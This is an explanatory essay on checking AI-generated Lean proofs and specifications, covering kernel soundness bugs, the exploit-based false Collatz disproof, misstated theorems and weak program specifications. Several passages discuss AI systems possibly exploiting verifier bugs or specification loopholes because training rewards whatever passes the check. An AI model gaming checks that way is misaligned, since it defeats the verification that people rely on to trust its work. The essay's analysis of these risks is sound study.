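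The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran many of the other checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and published the results as they came in. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these times for the first day:

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | 16:43 | no errors |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | about 18:17 | accepted every file |
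| nanoda, on the exported proof | 19:05 | accepted, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | 21:19 | accepted, after just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | about 21:55 | accepted every file, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |

Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This mattered because an altered copy could have defined the hypothesis differently. The main theorems used only the three standard axioms.

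To check that the code proved the right statement, the community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche both matched the theorem in Alpöge's files to the one in the challenge. The exported challenge takes up about 350 megabytes, and the exported proof about 61.6 gigabytes. Readers don't have to go through all 350 megabytes from scratch, because everything except the challenge's own statements comes from Mathlib and the software underneath it.

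The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not check the proof because it didn't support one of the definitions, so Sutherland used a newer version. The communities' statement of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier reported on the morning of November 22 that this run was still going. By then the official kernel had accepted all the files one by one, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. Maier also notes that some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean normally does before a proof reaches the kernel. This is allowed, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, which made agreement among several kernels more important.

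On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a rewritten proof with the same theorem statements. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a full Comparator run on this edition took five hours and finished the next day, and that all six kernels accepted the proof. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland ran Comparator with it and got the same result.

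Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. Rubinstein has been preparing a readable guide with the help of several AI systems. The November 22 version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo the day of Alpöge's announcement, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Masullo's draft was far more readable, but readers had to judge every step themselves.

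Some mathematicians feel that relying on a formal check isn't quite knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts results that people have verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because Friedman hasn't personally studied the arguments. That is true, but anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a fast machine can download the exported proof and repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes. They would then have to trust the people who designed the kernel and vetted the definition, but not Alpöge, Claude or Sutherland.

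### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Extensive testing had found no exception when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" on July 25, 2026. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it.

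The proof was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel was missing a check when it handled one complicated kind of definition. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Their release note (Lean, 2026) warned that the bug could also let a false proof pass Comparator.

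Nanoda didn't have this bug, but the week-old version that accepted the proof had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because it took separate bugs in two programs to defeat it, but that people need to keep both programs current. He also stresses that the bug was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. Lean4lean was written by different people but had the same bug as the official kernel, because that part of its code was a port of the official one and so was not an independent check.

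Kumar's example was one of several that summer. A week earlier, the developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. That bug didn't affect Comparator users, according to the release note from Lean (2026). After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in security and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda would have caught. A later note from Lean describes a bug that made both kernels accept a false proof. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness bugs, which OpenAI had found through adversarial testing with AI.

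Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, draws a less reassuring lesson than de Moura. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, argues that Lean's kernel is too complicated. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few basic rules and use them to construct features like recursive functions outside the kernel, where a programming mistake can't produce a contradiction. Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Selsam's findings, which de Moura published two days later, weaken that point, although they came from a deliberate search and not from a false theorem that somebody had believed. Paulson's objection to the kernel's complexity is stronger, and the developers seem to agree with at least part of it. De Moura says they are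 renovating the kernel and working on simpler ones.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that anyone who believes a Lean proof must also trust the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system underneath and the layer that turns a language model's output into Lean code. The compiler and operating system are part of the trusted computing base, though running different kernels on different machines makes a fault in either unlikely to go unnoticed. The translation layer doesn't need to be trusted, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of what produced it. The origin of the Lean code matters only for the theorem statement, if an AI system wrote that too.

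### A bet on the next false proof

So far, the danger comes mostly from people who set out to find these bugs. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. That could change, because AI companies train their systems with reinforcement learning on Lean proofs, which rewards whatever passes the check.

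In September 2026, Max, who works with formal methods and has a background in security, made a public bet with Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative. Max bet $256 that within a year somebody would publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and that the flaw would take at least 48 hours to find even though two or more experienced Lean programmers had examined the proof. Either a bug in Lean or a subtle misstatement would count as a flaw.

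They disagree less than the bet suggests. Thomas also expects AI systems to find more soundness bugs and use them to cheat, but doubts they can hide the cheating from people who know Lean well. An exploit usually needs unusual commands, which can go in only a limited number of places. The exported proof can't run code, so experts can safely take it apart and examine it in many ways. For example, the definition behind the Collatz disproof causes an error when written out as ordinary Lean source. The bug report came three days after that disproof was published, but according to Max, anyone who reviewed the proof could tell it was a cheat.

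Thomas is more worried about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and enormous proofs became common in 2026. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and says the current way of exporting proofs to other kernels doesn't scale to that size. Thomas also concedes that the case against Max's bet barely addresses mistakes on the trusted side, where a person writes a challenge file that doesn't mean what they think it does. More kernels wouldn't help there, since they would all be correct to accept the proof.

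## How a formal mathematical statement can miss the intended problem

Even a carefully written challenge file can be wrong, because ordinary mathematical writing leaves much for the reader to fill in. A textbook doesn't always specify whether "number" includes zero, or prove that an object exists before naming it. In Lean, every such question has to be settled, and Lean's conventions apply wherever the author hasn't chosen an answer.

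### Zero

The two-line Fermat statement on Xena is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Nobody can prove it, but an AI system with instructions to prove or refute it would have an easy job:

```lean
theorem fermat_refuted : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The proof substitutes 0, 0, 0 and 3 for a, b, c and n, and Lean checks that 3 ≥ 3 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but someone who saw only the theorem's name might mistakenly conclude that it disproves Fermat's Last Theorem.

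Including an extra case such as zero makes a claim about every number harder to prove and a claim about some number easier. No positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, but "some natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³" is true in Lean because its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Zero also makes Fermat's Last Theorem false if it is stated for all natural numbers. Forgotten boundary cases are therefore most dangerous in claims that something exists, because the wrong statement can be proved.

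### A value for something that doesn't exist

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example whose simplest form defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A mathematician would stop at the definition of n, because every natural number is the sum of itself and zero, so neither n nor r exists.

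A natural way to write n in Lean is:

```lean
noncomputable def leastNonSum : ℕ :=
  sInf {k : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ k}
```

`sInf` returns the smallest element of a nonempty set of natural numbers, and 0 for the empty set. Here the set is empty, so n is 0, r is 1, and the observation becomes 4 = 4. Lean accepts it without a warning.

This does little harm in this case because the identity holds for every number. But Lean would also accept a proof that n is even, or that n is less than ten. Mathlib has many conventions like this one, including the value it assigns to the zeta function at 1 and the rule that dividing by zero gives zero. The usual protection is to require a separate proof that the set has at least one element, and that proof would fail here.

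### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem of Paul Erdős in Lean on its own. One case of the problem uses the powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on), the powers of 4 (1, 4, 16, 64 and so on) and the powers of 7 (1, 7, 49 and so on). The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. The general problem allows any set of bases d, all of them at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

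The difficulty depends almost entirely on whether the lists include the 1s. If they do, a short argument is enough:

1. Merge the lists in order of size: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on.
2. Suppose the entries so far add up to S and can make every number from 0 to S. If the next entry, x, is at most S + 1, then adding it lets them make every number from 0 to S + x, with no gaps.
3. The next entry is always that small. For each base d, the powers already in the merged list add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the total S is at least x − 1.

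So every positive whole number is such a sum, not only the large ones. Without the 1s, the merged list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, whose terms cannot add up to 5, 6 or 8, and step 2 cannot begin. The harder version of the problem leaves out the 1s and can leave out more of the small powers. It also requires that the bases have no common divisor greater than 1.

Aristotle proved the version with the 1s. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Buzzard wanted someone who knew the problem to check the Lean statement "before everyone goes crazy". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two fairly obscure collections from 1997. But the original 1996 paper, by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, has a harder version, which Aristotle's proof does not appear to address. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant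 the harder version and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. As weak evidence against it, he noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so perhaps Erdős and his coauthors had overlooked it.

If Erdős did make a slip, the website and the Lean file both reproduce it, so comparing the Lean statement with the printed problem would not have revealed it.

The condition on the bases could also be misstated in Lean. When Lean divides one natural number by another, it rounds down, so 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 are all 0. A condition written with this division would require 0 + 0 + 0 to be at least 1. No set of bases meets this, so the theorem would be vacuous, meaning true only because its assumptions can never hold. An AI system could prove it in a line or two, and could prove the opposite conclusion just as easily.

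### Definitions under a correct-looking line

A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether an odd number can be perfect. Here is an attempt to state in Lean that none can:

```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

def NoOddPerfect : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, 1 < n → Odd n → ¬ IsPerfect n
```

The first definition is wrong, though the second would be correct if "perfect" meant what it should. Mathlib's `divisors` includes the number itself, so the divisors of any number above 1 add up to more than that number, and nothing above 1 counts as perfect. As a result, the formal version of a centuries-old question has a one-sentence proof. Testing the first definition on 6, which is a perfect number, exposes the mistake because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 is 12.

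That test is easy because the definition fits on one line and most readers know a perfect number. Other statements depend on much more code. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet have some of the geometry the conjecture involves. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another prize problem, is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. Buzzard pointed out in the discussion of problem 124 that, as of November 2025, Mathlib had elliptic curves but neither quantity.

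The classification of finite simple groups lists all the groups from which every finite group can be built. Most belong to infinite families, but 26 "sporadic" groups don't. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification. The formal statement is a few lines long, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard estimates that the statement's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At half a minute a line, reading them would take about 47 hours, and the reader would need to know the sporadic groups well enough to recognize a mistake. When Buzzard wrote in November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups.

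Buzzard adds that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a reasonable argument for a classification. If a definition described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, so "every finite simple group is on the list" would be false and could not be proved. But the argument doesn't rule out a list with too much on it, which would still contain every finite simple group. If one entry were loose enough to fit any group, the theorem would be trivial. A reader who trusts the proof could therefore look mainly for definitions that are too broad, which is less work than confirming all 5,600 lines but would still take more than an afternoon.

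### How often statements miss

Nobody has measured how often formal mathematics misstates the intended problem, and the available counts measure different things. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 (roughly 13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Those are mismatches between a paper and a file, not mistakes. For comparison, three of the papers that came without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error, which is the sort of mistake a kernel catches.

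Meta's attempt to translate textbooks went much worse. In spring 2026 the company announced that its AI system had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into a Lean library with 45,000 verified declarations and around 500,000 lines. Using AI to translate informal mathematics into a proof assistant's language is called autoformalization. Lean users then examined what the declarations meant, and Bastounis and colleagues quote several of these users. Jack McCarthy checked one book for which Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were formalized, and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly the results that Mathlib already contained, about 60% of the book by Meta's count, and had failed on everything else. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in that field.

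These reports cover one or two books, were written by annoyed people, and were chosen to support a paper's argument, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books. They do show how little "verified" meant in Meta's totals. Every declaration could compile even though, in at least one book, none of the statements McCarthy checked accurately represented the original. Meta's project did include checks for faithfulness and cheating, but other AI systems did most of that checking.

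*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) gives a cleaner measurement, though for proofs written in ordinary prose. A Google DeepMind team ran its research agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and mathematicians graded 200 of the candidate solutions. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős evidently meant.

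The startling proportion of 50 out of 63 does not generalize to mathematics as a whole. Problems that had stayed open for decades were mostly too hard for Aletheia, so the ones it could solve were likely to be those with a loophole in the wording. Similarly, an AI system searching for code that passes a weak specification mostly finds code that meets the specification without doing what was intended. A textbook exercise with a misprint would attract wrong solutions at a much lower rate. The figure is a good guide to the narrower but common situation in which an AI system suddenly solves an old problem and somebody has to judge how significant the result is. Joseph Myers, another contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive, lists an unexpectedly easy literal statement as one of several reasons why problems don't divide clearly into "solved" and "unsolved". Mathematicians can often reword such a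 problem to keep the idea and remove the easy argument, which makes the problem open again.

### What the Clay Institute asked about fluids

In the Navier–Stokes case the formal statement matched the official text, and experts still disagreed about whether OpenAI had answered the right question. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f

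Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force such as gravity. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer.

The official description, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the current copy of a text from 2000, accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

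| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | none | every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | repeating in every direction | none | the same |
| C | infinite | smooth, and fading at large distances and late times | for some start and some force, no smooth flow with bounded energy lasts forever |
| D | repeating in every direction | smooth, and fading at late times | for some start and some force, no smooth flow lasts forever |

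A and C could both be true. The opposite of A is that some flow breaks down with no force at all, but C also lets the solver choose a force, which makes it easier to prove. If both are true, fluids never blow up by themselves but do under some forces. Fefferman explains that the problem offers four statements to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents were launched. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

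The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region of space and time, that drives a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time 1 while its total energy stays bounded. To construct a force, one can take any incompressible flow and any pressure, put them into the left side of the equation, and define f as the result, so that the equation holds automatically. A flow whose speed becomes infinite is easy to write down. The problem is hard because for nearly all such flows f becomes infinite too, which C doesn't allow.

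OpenAI's flow is a vortex that tightens as it speeds up. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the vortex's radius shrinks like τ^½, its length shrinks very slightly more slowly, and its top speed grows slightly faster than 1/τ^½. When the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes about ten times narrower and its fluid a little more than ten times faster. The core's volume shrinks quickly enough that its energy goes to zero. The individual terms on the left side of the equation become infinite, but in the full construction they cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth. The vortex alone would leave an unbounded error in a ring around the core, so most of the construction is devoted to small pulses that ripple through this ring and cancel the error.

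### The dispute over the force

Two weeks later, Howlett reported in the Scientific American article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that many experts considered the outside force a loophole. Most groups had been working on the version without one, in which any breakdown has to come from the fluid itself. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that OpenAI had settled the Clay Institute's version, but that "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba disagreed, saying that every fluid we know of is under some outside force, so including one "makes complete sense". Córdoba is hardly neutral, having spent several years with Luis Martínez-Zoroa developing the method of building forces that cause blowup.

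Fefferman openly included the force in C and D, and OpenAI's staff gave those statements to the agents. Howlett therefore overstates the language model's role in writing that it in a sense found and exploited the loophole. The episode does resemble a faulty program passing a weak specification in how the result was selected. Anyone who tries four statements at once will announce the first one that yields a proof, and C and D are less demanding than a statement requiring breakdown without force.

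The strongest mathematical evidence that the force matters came ten days after the announcement. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, studied flows that share two features with OpenAI's vortex: perfect rotational symmetry in the shrinking core, and averaged speeds that grow at the same rates. They proved that these flows don't blow up if the force is real analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness, under which the force's values in any small region determine it everywhere else. Zero force and uniform gravity are both analytic. An analytic force makes the flow analytic too, so the core's symmetry has to extend to the whole surrounding region. That symmetry and the growth rates together rule out a blowup.

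So switching the force off near the point of breakdown can't make OpenAI's construction work for the unforced problem. Howlett describes this as showing that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force. That is fair if "method" means a construction with those two features, but the theorem doesn't rule out an unforced blowup of some other shape. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) also qualifies the word "contrived". It shows how to insert a tiny copy of OpenAI's vortex into any smooth flow. For a fluid that starts at rest, this means that close to every smooth force there is another that causes a breakdown, as long as the measure of "close" gives little weight to fine detail. The result fails under a stricter measure.

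None of this helps much in deciding what the problem's author and sponsor wanted. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Fefferman said, "I was thrilled that the problem was solved." According to the article, the prize version is about what can happen when the force is smooth. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026), who rewrote part of the proof for human readers, call the result a major advance on the prize problem, a slightly more careful phrase than "solved." But in an informal summary, the Clay Mathematics Institute asks people to show that the equations have a unique solution, which is much closer to A than to C.

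The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 11, 2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and didn't mention outside forces. It promised updates and called the institute's evaluation "deliberately unhurried". Under the prize rules, only a complete solution to the problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description" is eligible. At least two years must pass after publication, and the institute alone decides whether the solution satisfactorily answers the questions the description raises. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

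Fefferman's text and his reaction suggest that the official description deliberately included C, although it went beyond the question most specialists cared about, and that few of them expected anyone to pursue it. Specialists considered C too weak a specification of their question, but it was the specification the prize used. Lean could confirm that OpenAI had proved C, but a more careful formal statement of C would not have resolved Silvestre's dissatisfaction.

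In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge posted a paper on blowup with no outside force. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that they had not yet released the numerical calculation the argument depends on.

The official description once contained an ordinary misstatement. B and D are about a fluid whose motion repeats in every direction, but the original conditions required only the velocity to repeat, not the pressure. Fefferman has added the missing condition in a list of errata. Without it, the pressure could rise steadily in one direction and push all the fluid sideways, acting as an extra force that nobody chose. This made D too strong, because a solver would have had to show that no such push could keep the flow smooth, for example by carrying the fluid away from the force designed to break it. Mathematicians who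 work on fluids would assume the condition automatically, but a literal translation of the original into Lean would omit it.

### Whether an algorithm could resolve every ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can translate mathematics into Lean faithfully in every case. Their paper makes one claim about proofs and another about the meaning of statements, and the two have very different consequences for someone who relies on a checked theorem.

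A valid Lean proof doesn't establish that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In one small example, a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the theorem even though the written argument was wrong.

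They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, both an estimate and the method of proving it differ. Like those Asher found in the Fermat proof, these differences don't cast doubt on the result, but they support the plea that referees should still read the paper. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

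A formal statement can miss the intended problem when the original refers to a number that doesn't exist. Suppose a textbook contains an infinite numbered list of polynomials. For each polynomial p, the author defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and then states something obvious about 1/(n + 1). If such an n exists, the sentence is meaningful and true. If it doesn't, a faithful translator should refuse, because any version that Lean accepts must have added a default value.

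Telling these cases apart is extremely hard, even for a translator with a device that solves the halting problem, meaning that it can determine whether any given program ever stops. No ordinary computer can do that. The device could settle whether the equation has a solution for n = 0, then for n = 1, and so on. This search eventually finds an n with no solution if one exists. If every n has a solution, the search never ends, so it never establishes that the translator should refuse. Using results about Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, Bastounis and colleagues conclude that with nine or more unknowns, no method using the device works for every polynomial on the list. More elaborate definitions make the task harder still, without any upper limit. The paper informally describes faithful autoformalization as "harder than any computational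 problem".

The theorem is less of an obstacle for formal statements than this suggests. A translator doesn't have to know whether n exists to write down what the author claimed. "There is a smallest such n, and 1/(n + 1) has this property" is a precise Lean statement in either case. If no such n exists, the statement is false and has no proof, which is the right outcome for a claim about something that doesn't exist. The translation may change the emphasis, since the author may have taken n for granted without asserting its existence, but the reader can still see everything being claimed. The impossibility applies to a translator that must return something Lean accepts, including a proof, whenever the original makes sense, and must refuse otherwise. Meta gave its system roughly this job. Someone writing a challenge file has an easier one, because they leave the proof blank.

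The result also concerns the worst case. No method works for every polynomial on an endless list, but anyone can see that x + y = n always has a solution. Similarly, no program can decide for every program whether it stops, but programmers routinely prove that a particular loop stops. The Fermat statement, the two versions of problem 124 and the Clay Institute's four alternatives are all short, and someone who knows the subject can work out what each one means.

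A reader can't tell from the text which meaning its writer intended, and more computing power doesn't help. If a machine could solve every polynomial equation, it would settle both versions of a problem like 124, but we still wouldn't know whether Erdős meant to include the 1s.

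## How a program specification can be satisfied by the wrong program

A program specification can be wrong even when everyone agrees on what the program is for. It has to separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones for every input, and people easily leave out a condition that seems too obvious to write down.

### Too weak, too strong and vacuous

On an input that meets the precondition, a specification allows exactly the outputs that meet the postcondition. On any other input it allows every output, because the guarantee doesn't cover that input. Whether the specification is right depends on how this compares with what the people who asked for the program would accept:

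- It is too weak if it allows an output they would not accept.
- It is too strong if it forbids an output they would accept.
- It is vacuous if it allows everything for a trivial reason, for instance because no input meets the precondition.

Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. Here are five attempts:

| Precondition | Postcondition | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| the list isn't empty | the result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | none |
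| the list isn't empty | no number in the list is larger than the result | too weak: for 3, 1, 2 it allows 1,000,000 |
| the list isn't empty | the result is in the list and larger than every number in it | too strong: no number is larger than itself, so it forbids every output |
| none | the result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | too strong: an empty list has no largest number, so no program can comply |
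| the list has fewer than zero numbers | anything at all | vacuous |

A stricter precondition weakens the specification as a whole, because any output is acceptable for the inputs that the precondition excludes. The zlib theorem has a one-gibibyte limit, so any output satisfies it for larger files.

A specification that is too strong makes the proof fail, so people notice, but *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that they may waste a lot of time looking for the mistake in the program or the proof. When a specification is too weak, as with a mis-stated theorem, people get no such warning. In January 2022 the company Notional Finance found that a verified smart contract (a program that handles cryptocurrency) that was already in use could let someone spend the same money twice. Part of its specification was vacuous, and people inspecting it by hand had missed this.

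Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it isn't too strong and "complete" if it isn't too weak. Soundness means something different for Lean's kernel, where soundness bugs made the kernel accept too much. A specification that accepts too much can be sound in Lahiri's sense, but it isn't complete.

### Two specifications for "remove duplicates"

Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 has two readings, which might look like this in Lean:

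```lean
def OneCopy (input result : List Int) : Prop :=
  (∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ input) ∧ result.Nodup

def OnlySingles (input result : List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ input.count x = 1
```

The symbol ∈ means "is in", the double arrow means "if and only if", and `Nodup` means that no number occurs twice. `OneCopy` requires the result to contain the same numbers as the input, without repeats. `OnlySingles` requires it to contain exactly the numbers that occur once in the input.

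The request could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that repeats. Both readings call for the same numbers when the input has no repeats, so a test has to include a repeat, as in 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, to show which one somebody meant. According to Lahiri, a language model given this request will typically keep one copy of each number. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examined a set of programming exercises that included one where the repeated numbers should have been dropped, but OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a specification for keeping one copy. A program could have met that specification on every input and still failed the exercise.

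`OnlySingles` is a translation of the Python postcondition that Lahiri's 2026 article gives to settle the ambiguity. It rules out 1, 2, 3, 4 but allows 1, 1, 3, 4, because it limits how often a number occurs in the input, not in the result. A program that adds duplicates could therefore pass. Adding `result.Nodup` would fix this. Neither specification mentions order, so 4, 3, 1 would also pass, which is a fault only if the person who asked cares about order.

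### "Implies" in place of "if and only if"

Another of the exercises is to find the elements that two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote the specification in Dafny. Translated into Lean, it amounts to this:

```lean
def Common (a b result : List Int) : Prop :=
  (∀ x, x ∈ result → x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b) ∧ result.Nodup
```

The single arrow means "implies". Every number in the result must be in both lists, and the result can't contain repeats. The researchers who compiled the exercises read this specification and labelled it "strong", their highest grade.

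However, the specification doesn't require the result to include the shared numbers. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the answer should be 4 and 5, in either order, but the specification also allows 4 alone, 5 alone or an empty list. A program that always returns an empty list would therefore satisfy it, just as the sorting function that doesn't sort satisfies its own specification. Replacing → with ↔ fixes the specification, since every shared number must then appear.

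Experts understandably missed this. "The result contains numbers that are in both lists" sounds like a complete description of the task, and a reader who knows the task will fill in the missing half without noticing.

### Counting the wrong answers that a specification rejects

Lahiri found the mistake with a short script that tests specifications against known answers. It needs a few inputs with their correct outputs, but no program. It first checks that the specification allows each correct output. Then it makes small changes to those outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

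completeness score = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried

This example uses the numbers shared by 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10. Lahiri reports the first two alterations, and the other three are made up to complete the example.

| Altered output | With "implies" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | allowed | rejected |
| 5 | allowed | rejected |
| 4, 5, 9 | rejected (9 is in neither list) | rejected |
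| 4, 7, 5 | rejected (7 is only in the second list) | rejected |
| 4, 4, 5 | rejected (4 occurs twice) | rejected |
| Score | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |

Lahiri's script also gave GPT-4's specification a score of 0.6. A postcondition that is always true would score 0, and one that is always false would score 1, so the script first checks the correct outputs.

The score depends on which alterations the script tries. If all five had added a number from neither list, the faulty specification would have scored 1. A good specification can also score below 1, because some altered outputs are correct. For example, 5, 4 is as good an answer here as 4, 5. The list of altered outputs that passed is therefore the most useful thing the script produces. Someone who sees that the specification accepts 4 by itself as an output can tell at once that something is missing, whereas a score of 0.6 could have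 several causes.

The script's way of checking whether a specification rejects an output also has a technical weakness. The script has Dafny try to prove that the output meets the postcondition and counts a failure as a rejection, but a failure normally means only that Dafny didn't find a proof. Lahiri argues that this shortcut is reasonable because Dafny has just proved the same thing about the correct output, and the two proofs would differ only in a few values.

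The exercises came with 153 specifications, and the script could handle 64 of them. Its method of reading Dafny files was too simple for many of the others, but some were hard for Dafny itself. To confirm that 97 is prime, for instance, Dafny has to consider every number up to 96. With few exceptions, the specifications among the 64 that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66, and those labelled weak scored below it.

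At least three of the specifications labelled strong were too weak. One was the specification for shared elements. Another, for removing the elements of one list from another, also used "implies" where it needed "if and only if", so it too allowed an empty result. The third, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference be larger than the result. For the list 2, 9, 4, the answer should be 7, but 1,000 would also satisfy the specification.

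In three other exercises, the specification rejected an output that the tests listed as correct. The tests were wrong because somebody had made mistakes when copying them from Python, such as giving the cube of 5 as 25. When a specification and a test disagree, the script can't determine which one to fix.

### How often published specifications are wrong

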